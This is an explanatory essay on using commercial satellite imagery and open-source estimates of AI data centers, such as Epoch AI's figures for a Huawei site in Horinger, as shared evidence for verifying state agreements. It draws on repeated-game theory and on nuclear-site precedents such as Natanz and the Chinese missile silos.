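# Commercial satellite imagery and open-source intelligence on AI data centers as a public signal between states

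## Public signals, private intelligence and the open sources on data centers

*Huawei Horinger* (2026), a public web page by the independent research institute Epoch AI, shows dated satellite images of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, China, beside an estimate that the site's computers can draw 170 megawatts of electricity. Anyone in Washington or Beijing can look at both.

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers with chips designed to train and run AI models. The largest now need as much electricity as a city. Their owners often keep the details private, but over the past few years a small number of analysts outside government have worked out where many of these sites are and how large they are, mostly from images and documents. This is open-source intelligence, which is analysis based only on material that anyone may lawfully obtain, including material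 they have to buy. Much of it is commercial satellite imagery, which companies sell, as distinct from the images governments take with their own satellites.

The results matter to governments. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it's hard to judge how well the restrictions work without some idea of China's computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, also sees the images as one way to check whether states comply with any future AI agreements.

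### Private signals, public signals and common knowledge

A private signal is evidence that only one party holds. The usual example is a secret intelligence report based on a government's own satellite photographs of a rival's site or on information from someone it has recruited there. A public signal is evidence about a state's conduct that every party sees and knows the others see.

The last part of that definition matters more than it seems. Suppose Washington had accurate secret intelligence on the buildings in Inner Mongolia. Beijing could get the same facts from Huawei, but it wouldn't know how much Washington knew. If an American official complained about the site, his Chinese counterpart couldn't tell whether the complaint was based on a photograph or a guess.

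Economists and philosophers use the term common knowledge for a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. An event in plain view of everybody, like an announcement in a crowded room, creates common knowledge at once, without anyone reasoning through the endless layers. A dated photograph on a public web page comes close, but not everyone who can open the page has done so. The Horinger images are a public signal in the full sense only if officials on both sides look at them and expect that the other side has looked too. Press coverage helps, because each retelling makes it harder for either government to pretend that it hasn't heard. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, for instance, retold Epoch AI's findings to Spanish readers.

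A secret report can be correct and still fail as shared evidence, because the rival can't inspect it. The government that holds it usually doesn't want to show it, since a photograph reveals how sharp the satellite's camera is and a document may help identify whoever leaked it. If officials announce the conclusion but withhold the evidence, the rival has only the word of a competitor who might have made the same claim if it were false. Third countries are in no better position to tell a true report from a bluff.

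ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's AI chips from public information and expresses the hope that the US government "secretly maintains a credible estimate" of its own. Such an estimate may exist and could guide American export policy very well, but Beijing could neither check it nor be sure that it existed.

Open-source intelligence is also not always public. An analyst who buys a satellite picture and sells an interpretation of it to a single client has done open-source intelligence but produced a private signal. When an analyst does publish, readers get both the picture and the analyst's inference from it, and the inference is easier to dispute. A Chinese official could accept that a photograph shows cooling towers in Horinger and still reject Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips are inside the buildings.

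### Why a large AI data center shows from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to be removed from the building. A large AI site does this with rows of big chillers with fans on top, usually on the roof or around the walls. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a public database of such sites, Epoch AI says outsiders can find them mainly because the chillers are too massive to hide easily. Analysts can also estimate a site's electrical capacity from the size and number of its cooling units.

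Most data center sites have a substation, a yard of transformers that lower the high-voltage power from the grid to a level the buildings can use. Most also have a long row of diesel generators in case the grid fails, and some have their own gas turbines.

Large data centers also take up a lot of land. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as larger than 450 soccer fields, with enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Construction on that scale takes many months and leaves bare earth that even a low-resolution satellite image will show. Small data centers are harder to spot because some are inside ordinary city buildings.

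The Federation of American Scientists recounts an argument that two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, made in late 2024. They argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number of chips, their type and their electricity use are hard to determine from them. The Federation accepts that satellites cannot see chips, but defends images as a way to check visible equipment and construction and to make rough estimates of capacity. Neither side thinks images are enough by themselves, and analysts combine them with written records.

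### Pictures

Most of the images are optical. An optical satellite records the visible and near-infrared sunlight that the ground reflects, so its images look like photographs taken from a great height. It cannot image the ground through cloud or in darkness.

What an analyst can make out depends on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Sentinel-2, a European satellite program, provides free images at 10 meters, which show cleared land and roofs. Companies such as Airbus, Vantor and Planet Labs sell sharper images, and the Federation of American Scientists gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At 30 centimeters, an analyst can count individual cooling fans. More than 1,100 pixels at that resolution fit inside one Sentinel-2 pixel. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha whose fans are 5.5 meters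 across. Such a fan is about 18 pixels wide at 30 centimeters but only half a pixel wide at 10 meters, too small to see.

Some free satellite images arrive often and go back years, but they are less sharp than paid ones. Epoch AI uses them to see when builders cleared a site and put the roofs on. To see the cooling equipment, it buys sharper images from an archive or pays a company to take new ones. Google Earth is free and often quite sharp, but its images may be months old.

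Radar satellites send microwave pulses to the ground and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Several companies sell radar images. They are good for detecting new buildings or changes in the ground, but they are much harder for a layman to read than photographs, which is a drawback in evidence meant to persuade a rival. Epoch AI does not list radar among its sources.

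Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, and heat is a data center's main by-product. But the free thermal images from orbit are coarse. A pixel from the American Landsat satellites' thermal sensor is about 100 meters across, which is enough to blur a cooling yard into its surroundings. Epoch AI has sometimes used thermal images from drones, which fly low enough to capture finer detail, to judge whether a site is running.

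Aerial photographs, from drones or ordinary planes, can be sharper than any image a satellite company sells. In March 2025 a plane flying on behalf of an environmental law group photographed Colossus, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, clearly enough to count the gas turbines there. But such flights need permission, and a foreign group cannot expect to be allowed to fly over Inner Mongolia. Satellites need no such permission, which is a large part of their value as evidence between states.

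### Records

Companies building data centers in the United States must file documents with local authorities, many of which publish them online. The most useful are air quality permits, which companies need for their diesel generators. The applications normally list the number of generators and the power of each. Some also include blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. 404 Media noted in its report on the mapping work that public access to these documents varies by state and county.

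Power filings provide information about the electricity supply to data centers. Grid operators publish notices of large new customers, and the Memphis utility released an annotated satellite picture that marked two of the substations for xAI's site and their capacity. Companies also disclose information in annual reports, press releases and, in Musk's case, posts on X. Fewer documents are available in China, but Epoch AI used a local government notice about one of the Horinger buildings.

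Trade and chip-sales records track hardware rather than buildings. ChinaTalk's count includes chips that China bought legally, smuggled in or made domestically, and chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. Epoch AI has a global sales database, which it assembled from financial reports and analysts' estimates because chip makers seldom publish exact figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. *Methodology* (2026) explains how Epoch AI works out who owns the chips. Nvidia, the largest seller, has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the big American buyers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against those companies' reported spending.

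Sales records help an analyst guess which chips a building contains once an image has shown whose building it is and when it opened, but they don't include locations.

### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Two kinds of number recur in this work, one for electricity and one for computing.

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A site that draws one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a million American homes. IT power is the electrical power that a site's computing equipment can draw. Total facility power is IT power plus cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Peak PUE, short for peak power usage effectiveness, is the ratio between the two:

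peak PUE = total facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

Engineers more often quote ordinary PUE, which is based on the energy a site uses over a period. Peak PUE is a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022, that would match a site's performance. Performance means the theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations (simple arithmetic on low-precision numbers) that the chips could do per second. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ of them. Nvidia's data sheet gives double that figure, which applies only with a technique that skips over zeros. Epoch AI leaves the technique out because most large training runs don't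 use it.

Horinger has 170 MW of IT power. Across the 96 sites that Epoch AI now covers, total facility power is 19.6 GW and IT power is 15.1 GW, a ratio of about 1.3. If Horinger has the same ratio, it would need about 170 × 1.3 = 221 MW from the grid at full load. Epoch AI puts the performance of Horinger's chips at 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and dividing by an H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives roughly 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The three buildings now running there hold more chips than that. Xataka reports about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, each weaker than an H100.

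Both measures describe capacity. A site with 170 MW of IT power may be using less today, and Epoch AI says that average consumption typically runs at 60 to 80 percent of the maximum. ChinaTalk's writers, who use H100e, warn that memory and software also determine how useful a chip is, and say they use raw operations because they have no better measure.

### Who makes the estimates

Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021, is the main source of free data on AI data centers. It opened its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, and anyone may download the data and republish it with credit. A public viewer shows images of each site by date, with labels on the cooling units, generators and substations. The images that Epoch AI buys still carry the copyright marks of the companies that took them. Epoch AI also sells custom research and advice. In *A new map reveals the true scale of America's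 AI data center*, Jacobs quotes Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain on the purpose of the free map: insiders have plenty of proprietary data, "but many people do not." He was talking about public debate in general, though most governments arguably lack such data too.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, uses much the same material to build a model of the data center industry, which it sells to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. The firm publishes some of this work in its newsletter. In August 2025, for example, it counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, and estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW. The rest is open-source intelligence but not a public signal, because a subscriber in one capital cannot know who subscribes in another.

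Several directories list data centers without measuring them in this way. They include Data Center Map, Baxtel and the Open Source Data Center Atlas from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The directories draw on permits, news articles and similar material, and the Federation of American Scientists finds that their completeness and accuracy vary.

The Federation, a nonprofit that has long analyzed satellite images of nuclear sites, has published a free guide to doing the same for data centers. The guide's author had worked on Epoch AI's database and used that project's annotated images for one of the two case studies. The free estimates therefore come from a small circle, and when two of its members agree, a skeptical government might fairly ask whether their findings are independent.

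## Why two rivals gain from seeing the same evidence

A government that doubts Epoch AI's estimates may still be better off if its rival can read them too. Economists worked out why in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly by studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output and keep prices high. Courts won't enforce such an agreement, so members must punish cheats themselves, using whatever evidence they can get. Two states that agreed to limit their AI data centers would face much the same problem.

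Game theorists call this a repeated game with imperfect monitoring. The same parties face the same choice repeatedly, so each can base its next move on what it thinks the other did last time. But each sees only a signal of the other's conduct, such as a price or a satellite image, that is more likely if the other cheated but doesn't prove it.

### Price wars without a cheat

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a cartel whose members sell identical goods at one market price. Each firm knows its own output and the price, but not how much the others produce. The price drops if a member secretly overproduces or if demand is weak. So the firms settle on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm makes only its share of the monopoly output. When the price falls below it, every firm goes back to ordinary competition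 for a fixed number of periods, then they all resume cooperating.

A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. If the threat is large enough, no firm overproduces, and every price war follows a slump in demand. The firms know this but fight the price war anyway, because if they let low prices pass, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all do it. A single firm would not gain by staying out of the war, since the others will be selling freely whatever it does.

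This works only if the firms switch together, so, as Green and Porter write, they "must all observe the realization of a common variable." Their appendix describes a hypothetical trade association that sends every member the same price data each week. In a normal week the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks, so the industry has about one a year. Those numbers are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railroads in the 1880s, which is some evidence that real firms behave this way, though a railroad cartel is very different from arms control.

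Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. They split a party's payoff into what it earns now and the value of the future that follows each possible signal. A promised or threatened future counts only if the parties would carry it out when the time came. They also show that an efficient agreement can rely on the extremes of what is achievable, with a good signal leading to one extreme and a bad signal to another. Finally, they prove that the set of achievable outcomes never shrinks as the parties become more patient.

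### One public report

Suppose two states each choose, in every period, whether to hold back on building data centers or race to build them. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 1 |

Economists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. In any one period, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both do better if both hold back than if both race. If they faced this choice only once, both would race.

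Both states have a discount factor of 0.9, so a payoff next period is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now. The value of a whole future can be expressed as an average per period, with a weight of 0.1 on the present and 0.9 on everything after it. A state that earned 3 forever would have a value of 3.

After each period, one public report comes out, and it is either clean or suspicious. A suspicious report might be a published estimate that one of the states has more computing capacity than the agreement allows. It appears with probability 0.1 if both states restrain (a false alarm) and 0.6 if one of them races. These probabilities are invented for illustration. Both states restrain until a suspicious report appears, then race in every later period.

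Let V be the value of restraint under this rule. A state gets 3 now. Then, with probability 0.9, the report is clean and the state is back where it started, and with probability 0.1 the racing begins and it gets 1 per period from then on:

V = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 1)

This gives V = 0.39 ÷ 0.19, or about 2.05. A state that cheats for one period gets 4 now but has only a 0.4 chance of a clean report:

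0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 2.05 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 1.68

Since 2.05 is more than 1.68, both states keep to restraint. The threat to race after a suspicious report is also credible. Once the report is out, each state knows that the other has seen it and is about to race. Against a rival that races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0.

Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, analyze the same game with every payoff one lower, which doesn't affect the choices. If p is the chance of a clean report when both sides restrain and q is the chance when one side races, the rule works whenever the discount factor is above 1 ÷ (3p − 2q). Here p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, so the threshold is about 0.53. The discount factor can be read as the chance that the contest will still be going next period. If periods are years, the agreement would hold even if governments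 were fairly impatient, but it would fail if they thought there was roughly an even chance each year that one side's lead would settle the contest. Green and Porter likewise assume an industry that is stable over time, and an AI race may not be.

### What false alarms cost

The agreement is worth 2.05 to each side, compared with 3 under perfect information. Neither side cheats, so the whole difference comes from false alarms. If each period has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, restraint has about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods.

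If the false alarm rate falls to 0.02 and nothing else changes, the value of restraint rises to about 2.69, and the chance that restraint lasts ten periods rises to about 82 percent. Better detection would not raise either figure under this rule. It would make cheating less attractive, but the states already do better by not cheating, and they would still lose as much to false alarms.

The states could also shorten the punishment, as the firms do in Green and Porter's model. Suppose the false alarm rate is the original 0.1, and both states race for two periods after a suspicious report and then go back to restraint. Restraint is worth about 2.71 and cheating about 2.66, so the agreement still holds, but only narrowly. One period of racing is too short to deter cheating, which would be worth 2.85, compared with 2.83 for restraint.

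There is a limit to what softer punishment can achieve. Let f be the false alarm rate and d the chance of a suspicious report when one side cheats. Cheating brings an extra 1 today, and the only thing that deters it is the rise from f to d in the chance of punishment. The smaller that rise, the heavier the punishment has to be, and honest states bear it with probability f every period. If the punishment is just heavy enough to deter, restraint is worth

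3 − f ÷ (d − f)

which is 2.8 with the original figures and about 2.97 with a false alarm rate of 0.02. The discount factor has dropped out of the formula, so more patience would not raise this ceiling. For an analyst who wants to help two states keep such an agreement, the number to get down is the ratio of false alarms to extra detections.

The ceiling exists because the report doesn't show who cheated, so both sides suffer whenever one comes under suspicion. The same happens in Green and Porter's cartel, where the firms can't tell which of them overproduced. If a report identified the suspect, the agreement could require that state to hold back for a period while its rival built freely. The suspect would earn 0 and its rival 4, for a total of 4. That is more than the total of 2 from a period of racing, because part of what the suspect loses would go to its rival.

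Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved the general result in 1994. As Hörner and Olszewski (2006) summarize it in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, imperfect monitoring puts virtually no restriction on what players can achieve if they are patient enough and the public signal makes cheating sufficiently identifiable. Such results, called folk theorems, show that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on it. van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2015) point out that the 1994 theorem relies on the strong assumptions that players are arbitrarily patient and monitoring is sufficiently rich.

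Hörner and Olszewski use a stronger version of the identifiability condition that is easy to check. Every combination of actions must produce its own distinct pattern of signals, and there must be at least as many possible signals as combinations. Two states that each choose between restraining and racing have four combinations, so a report with only two possible results, clean or suspicious, fails the condition. A report with a separate verdict on each state has four possible results, and it meets the condition if each verdict depends on that state's own conduct. Satellite images suit this kind of report because a photograph of a building in Inner Mongolia leaves little doubt about whose territory it is on, whereas a price can't show which firm overproduced.

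### Two private reports

Now suppose there is no public report, and each state's intelligence service reports secretly to its own government. Each report has the same chance of being suspicious as before, 0.1 under mutual restraint and 0.6 if one side races, but the two reports are independent. Both states try to follow the old rule, which is to race permanently after a suspicious report.

If a state gets a suspicious private report after the first period, in which both sides restrained, it can work out that the report is a false alarm. It could do the same with a public report, but the two cases differ in what it expects the rival to do next. With probability 0.9, the rival's own report was clean, so the rival doesn't know that anything is wrong and will keep restraining.

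To see whether the state should carry out its threat, one needs the value of each situation it could be in:

1. If it races against a rival that is still restraining, it gets 4 now and continues until the rival's service notices. The value W satisfies W = 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.4 × W + 0.6 × 1), so W is about 1.47.
2. If it restrains against a rival that has begun to race, it gets 0 until its own service notices. That is worth about 0.84.
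3. If both are still restraining, and both follow the rule from then on, the value is about 1.83.
4. If both race, it is 1.

Punishing is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.47 + 0.1 × 1, or about 1.42. Ignoring the report is worth 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 0.84, or about 1.73, so the state does better to ignore it. The rival can do the same sums, so it knows the state won't carry out its threat. It can then race without much risk, and the agreement breaks down.

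Even after many clean reports, a state does better to ignore a suspicious one. The suspicious report does make the state more worried, because the rival might have started racing some time ago after a false alarm of its own. But the state would put the chance that the rival is still restraining at about 39 percent, and ignoring the report is better whenever that chance is above about 30 percent.

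Reducing false alarms in the secret reports does not help either. If each service cuts its false alarm rate to 0.02, punishing after the first suspicious report is worth 1.46 and ignoring it is worth 2.48, so each state is more tempted to ignore it than before. With fewer false alarms, a state that gets a suspicious report can be surer that the other has seen nothing. The public report worked because it let each side predict the other's next move, which a secret report does badly however accurate it is.

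In some classes of game, subtler strategies recover some cooperation when signals are private, as Kandori (2001) noted in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*. *Efficiency in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* shows that two very patient players can come close to full efficiency without communicating.

### Telling each other

Two states that see different evidence could tell each other what they've seen. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, studied this for cartels whose members can't see one another's prices. Each firm sees only its own sales, which can fall because a rival secretly cut its price or by chance. A firm with poor sales suspects cheating while a firm with good sales doesn't, so they have trouble acting together. Matsushima and Kandori constructed equilibria in which the firms voluntarily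 report what they observed, and proved folk theorems for games with this kind of communication.

The difficulty is getting honest reports. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, observes that a player would not want to trigger a sanction that also hurts him. In the example above, a state that announced a suspicious report would start a race worth 1 per period to itself, while silence would leave restraint in place. It would therefore keep quiet, so the other side could cheat safely. Compte finds that players can reduce the losses from deterrence by delaying their reports and revealing several periods' observations together.

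Compte also finds that the number of players matters. With three or more, the group may be able to detect cheating without everyone's report, so no one can block a punishment by staying silent. When that holds, he gets a folk theorem. He doesn't get a similar one for two players, the case that fits Washington and Beijing, but he shows that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

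An outside analyst could be the missing witness. Epoch AI would not suffer as either government would if the two fell out over Horinger, so it lacks their reason to withhold a finding. This goes beyond what Compte proved, since his witnesses are the players themselves, and outside analysts may have other reasons to distort what they publish. Still, it is a reason two rivals with excellent spy satellites might want a third party to publish what those satellites can already see.

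### Nearly the same report

Real evidence will often be almost public. Two governments might buy images of the same site from different companies, or one might read a web page before a correction and the other after it. They would usually draw the same conclusion, but not always.

Mailath and Morris show that small gaps of this kind can undermine cooperation. Suppose two states follow the rule of racing for good after one suspicious report, but each gets its own copy of the report, and the copies very occasionally differ. One state sees a suspicious copy and begins to race, then sees a long run of clean copies. If clean reports are rarer when both sides race than when only one does, this run suggests that the rival is still holding back and never saw the suspicious copy. Eventually the state is so confident of this that it would rather stop racing. The threat of permanent punishment is then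 no longer credible, and the rule fails as an equilibrium however rarely the copies differ. Clean reports on data centers probably are rarer when both sides race, since two states building in secret should raise more suspicion than one.

Under general conditions, rules that depend only on recent signals are essentially the only ones that still coordinate behavior when the signal isn't quite public. Mailath and Morris say such rules have bounded recall, meaning that the last few signals, up to some fixed number, are enough to determine what everybody does. A disagreement about an old report therefore eventually stops affecting behavior. Hörner and Olszewski show that patient players lose little by using only such rules, at least if the signals are rich enough and the players can also see a shared random event, such as a public coin toss. Two states would therefore be wise to tie any penalty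 to recent reports and let old suspicions lapse.

### When a public signal does harm

Stephen Morris and the economist Hyun Song Shin had already warned about public information in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). They imagine many people who each want to choose an action close to both the truth and what everybody else chooses. Each person has a private estimate of the truth and also sees a shared public estimate. Because the public estimate also helps people guess what others will do, they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and its errors affect everyone's choices.

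Suppose that the typical error of the public estimate is four times that of the private ones, and that people put three-quarters of the weight in their payoffs on matching others. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public estimate about 6 percent of the weight, but in equilibrium people give it 20 percent. If the private estimates have an average squared error of 0.0625, people's actions have an average squared error of 0.08, so people would be closer to the truth on average if the public estimate had not been published.

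Lars Svensson argued in a 2006 comment that the 2002 paper "Is Actually Pro-Transparency, Not Con." In the model, a slightly more precise public signal does harm only if people care more about matching others than about the truth and the private signals are at least eight times as precise as the public one, where precision is one divided by the average squared error. Svensson thought this unlikely for central banks' economic forecasts, the case most readers had in mind. He also showed that a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than none. George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan added in 2007, in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, that the result depends on whether matching others benefits the group. In Morris and Shin's model it doesn't, because one person's gain from matching is another's loss.

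Two states trying to keep an agreement gain jointly from coordinating, so Angeletos and Pavan's point favors publishing. Svensson's eightfold condition is less reassuring here than for central banks. A government with an agent inside a data center could easily know the center's chip count several times more accurately than anyone working from images of the cooling units. If its officials still planned around the published number because allies, legislators and the press were using it, they would make the mistake that Morris and Shin describe. The risk is greatest for decisions a government makes alone, such as how many chips to buy next year.

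### What a source must satisfy

Each government has to be nearly certain that the other has seen the report. Mailath and Morris borrow a precise definition of "nearly certain". An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. An agreement doesn't need full common knowledge, but p has to be close to 1. A regular publication date would help, because each side would then know when the other was reading the report.

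The two governments also have to interpret the report in the same way. Mailath and Morris model this step separately from seeing the report, giving each player a function that turns what the player saw into a shared category, such as clean or suspicious. If Washington thinks that 170 MW in Horinger is a breach and Beijing thinks it is an ordinary cloud data center, they have received two private signals from the same web page. The states would need to agree in advance on what counts as suspicious, such as any undeclared site above a certain capacity. They have no such agreement.

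The report has to depend on what the two states do, and its false alarm rate has to be well below its detection rate. It should also show which state's conduct is in question.

Lastly, neither state should be able to control the report. The theorems assume that the probability of each signal is fixed once the players have acted. A state that can hide a site, or persuade a satellite company to withhold its images, can race without the report showing it, and a state that can plant evidence can make its rival appear to be racing. Governments also have security reasons for limiting what outsiders publish about their data centers, and these may conflict with all of the conditions above.

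## How outside analysts brought secret nuclear sites into public view

Private groups have been publishing satellite images of nuclear and missile sites for more than twenty years. Governments have confirmed some of their findings, disputed others and corrected a few. No two states have yet relied on published satellite images to uphold an agreement about data centers.

The work usually starts with a tip, because the earth is too big to search without one. The analyst then gets pictures of the place and looks for signatures. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) uses this term for features that, alone or together, reveal what kind of facility it is. For example, coal-fired and nuclear power stations both have generator halls, big cooling systems and power lines, but only the coal station has black heaps of fuel next to a conveyor.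 The report, written for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, advises analysts to attach a word such as "possible" or "probable" to every conclusion, since readers will otherwise take it as certain.

### Natanz and Arak

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, announced at a press conference in Washington on August 14, 2002, that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak (NCRI, *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime*, 2002).

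A small nonprofit in Washington, the Institute for Science and International Security, used the group's information to locate both sites and bought satellite pictures of them from DigitalGlobe. The Natanz picture dates from September 16, according to a Reuters caption in Islamweb's *Iran Rejects U.S. Nuclear Weapons Charges*. On December 12, David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the institute published their interpretation of the pictures in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2002), and CNN broadcast the pictures the same day.

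Albright and Hinderstein wrote that the Arak site "appears to be a heavy water plant under construction." Heavy water is water enriched in deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and one type of reactor needs it. None of Iran's known reactors used enough heavy water to justify such a plant, so Albright and Hinderstein suspected that Iran was planning another reactor, but they couldn't find one. A 2005 picture in Pabian's report shows a heavy-water reactor under construction at Arak.

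The opposition group that alerted Albright and Hinderstein to Natanz had said the site would make reactor fuel. The two analysts thought this unlikely and judged from the buildings that it was possibly a uranium enrichment plant, most likely one using gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations use uranium with a low concentration of this isotope, while bombs need a high concentration.

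The institute was right about Natanz, but it says it based its view on the satellite image "and other sources," including confidential ones. Readers could not inspect the confidential sources, so the most famous success of open-source intelligence was based partly on evidence that was not public.

The group may not have discovered the site either. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on his blog Arms Control Wonk, the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis quotes a December 2002 story by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Hibbs reported that American intelligence agencies had suspected both sites for about a year, based on their own satellite images and Iran's purchases abroad. Around the middle of 2002, the United States gave the exact coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects nuclear sites. Lewis believes that someone then leaked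 the information to the opposition group, which garbled it. A record of the IAEA board's March 2003 meeting, IAEA (2003), instead dates the arrival of the information to September 2002.

Several governments knew about Natanz before the public did, and Iran knew that the IAEA was aware of the site. According to Daily Alert's digest of the agency's findings, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an Iranian vice president in September 2002 whether Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility there. The vice president agreed to a visit.

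Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* shows that American officials spoke more openly about the sites once the pictures were public. In August a State Department spokesman wouldn't comment on the opposition group's claims because they touched on intelligence. On December 13, the day after the pictures came out, another spokesman, Richard Boucher, discussed both sites at length. He could now point to evidence that the Iranians, the press and every other government could also see. The department said the photographs "reinforce already-grave" concerns, as VOA's *State Department* (2002) reported. Boucher also went well beyond what anyone could check in the pictures, saying that Iran had meant to harden and bury Natanz and probably never meant to declare it.

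Iran didn't claim that the pictures were fake or showed something else. Its foreign minister said that its nuclear work had "peaceful ends" and that the country needed the electricity. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that President Khatami acknowledged the enrichment plant in a television speech on February 9, 2003. ElBaradei toured Natanz on February 21 and 22. It isn't possible to say how much of this the pictures caused, since Iran had already agreed to a visit and then asked to postpone it.

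Natanz was a secret in July 2002, but by the following February Iran had acknowledged that it was an enrichment plant. Its purpose remained in dispute. Experts quoted at the time said it could serve a power program as easily as a weapons program, and photographs could not show which one Iran intended.

### Closing the roof

Lewis points out that the IAEA received the coordinates of Natanz when two enormous pits there lay open, the best possible moment to buy incriminating satellite images. Iran had tried to hide the rest of the site. Pabian describes buried power connections, an electrical substation inside what looked like a workshop, and a fake warehouse over the only vehicle entrance to the underground halls. The cover story was that the site was for combating desertification.

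Syria hid a reactor from outside analysts more successfully. It began building the reactor in 2001 by the Euphrates, at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. The builders put most of the reactor below ground and enclosed the rest in a false shell, so that from above it resembled the Byzantine fortresses along that stretch of river. They also kept visible security to a minimum. No independent analyst had publicly identified the reactor when Israeli aircraft destroyed it in 2007.

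Researchers later dated the start of construction to about the end of July 2001, using free images with pixels of 80 to 250 meters. They looked for the last picture in which the building is absent, and Pabian calls the date of that picture a negation date. The archive had been of little use until somebody knew where to look.

The same contest continues at Taleghan 2, a former nuclear weapons development site in Iran that Israel bombed in October 2024. *Recent Satellite Imagery shows the Construction of a Concrete Sarcophagus* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) describes rebuilding there since May 2025. Images from the autumn showed a long metal cylinder that resembled a chamber for testing high explosives. Workers then put up an arched building over it and began covering the building with concrete. By mid-January the facility was "unrecognizable," Albright and colleagues wrote, and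 someone looking at it for the first time would have seen little but concrete.

### Watching Yongbyon

Pictures have served a different purpose at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, because the site was already known. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002, let some back in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009. Outside analysts kept publishing on the site throughout. The Institute for Science and International Security's list of its publications, *All Reports*, includes a set of Yongbyon photographs from March 2003.

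In November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall full of centrifuges at Yongbyon. Analysts then knew which building was the enrichment plant and could follow changes to its exterior in satellite images. In August 2013, Albright and his colleague Robert Avagyan reported that the building's floor space had recently doubled. In the subtitle, they asked whether North Korea was doubling its enrichment capacity. They left this as a question because the larger building could hold twice as many centrifuges, but the new space could also be used for storage or still be empty.

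### The silo fields

Outside analysts had the least help in the case of the Chinese missile silos. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, found rows of construction sites in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, counted 120 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the United States from China. The lead seems to have come from their own research, since Eveleth had earlier worked with Lewis on a list of the units in China's missile force.

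The pair had spent weeks poring over commercial satellite images, according to Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), a reprint of the *Washington Post* story that broke the news on June 30. Lendon reported for CNN that they compared images from the previous four months with new ones from Planet Labs. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *U.S.: China is building nuclear missile silos in desert* lists the features they matched: round excavations, long trenches for communications cables, and surface structures like the silos and control centers at other Chinese launch sites.

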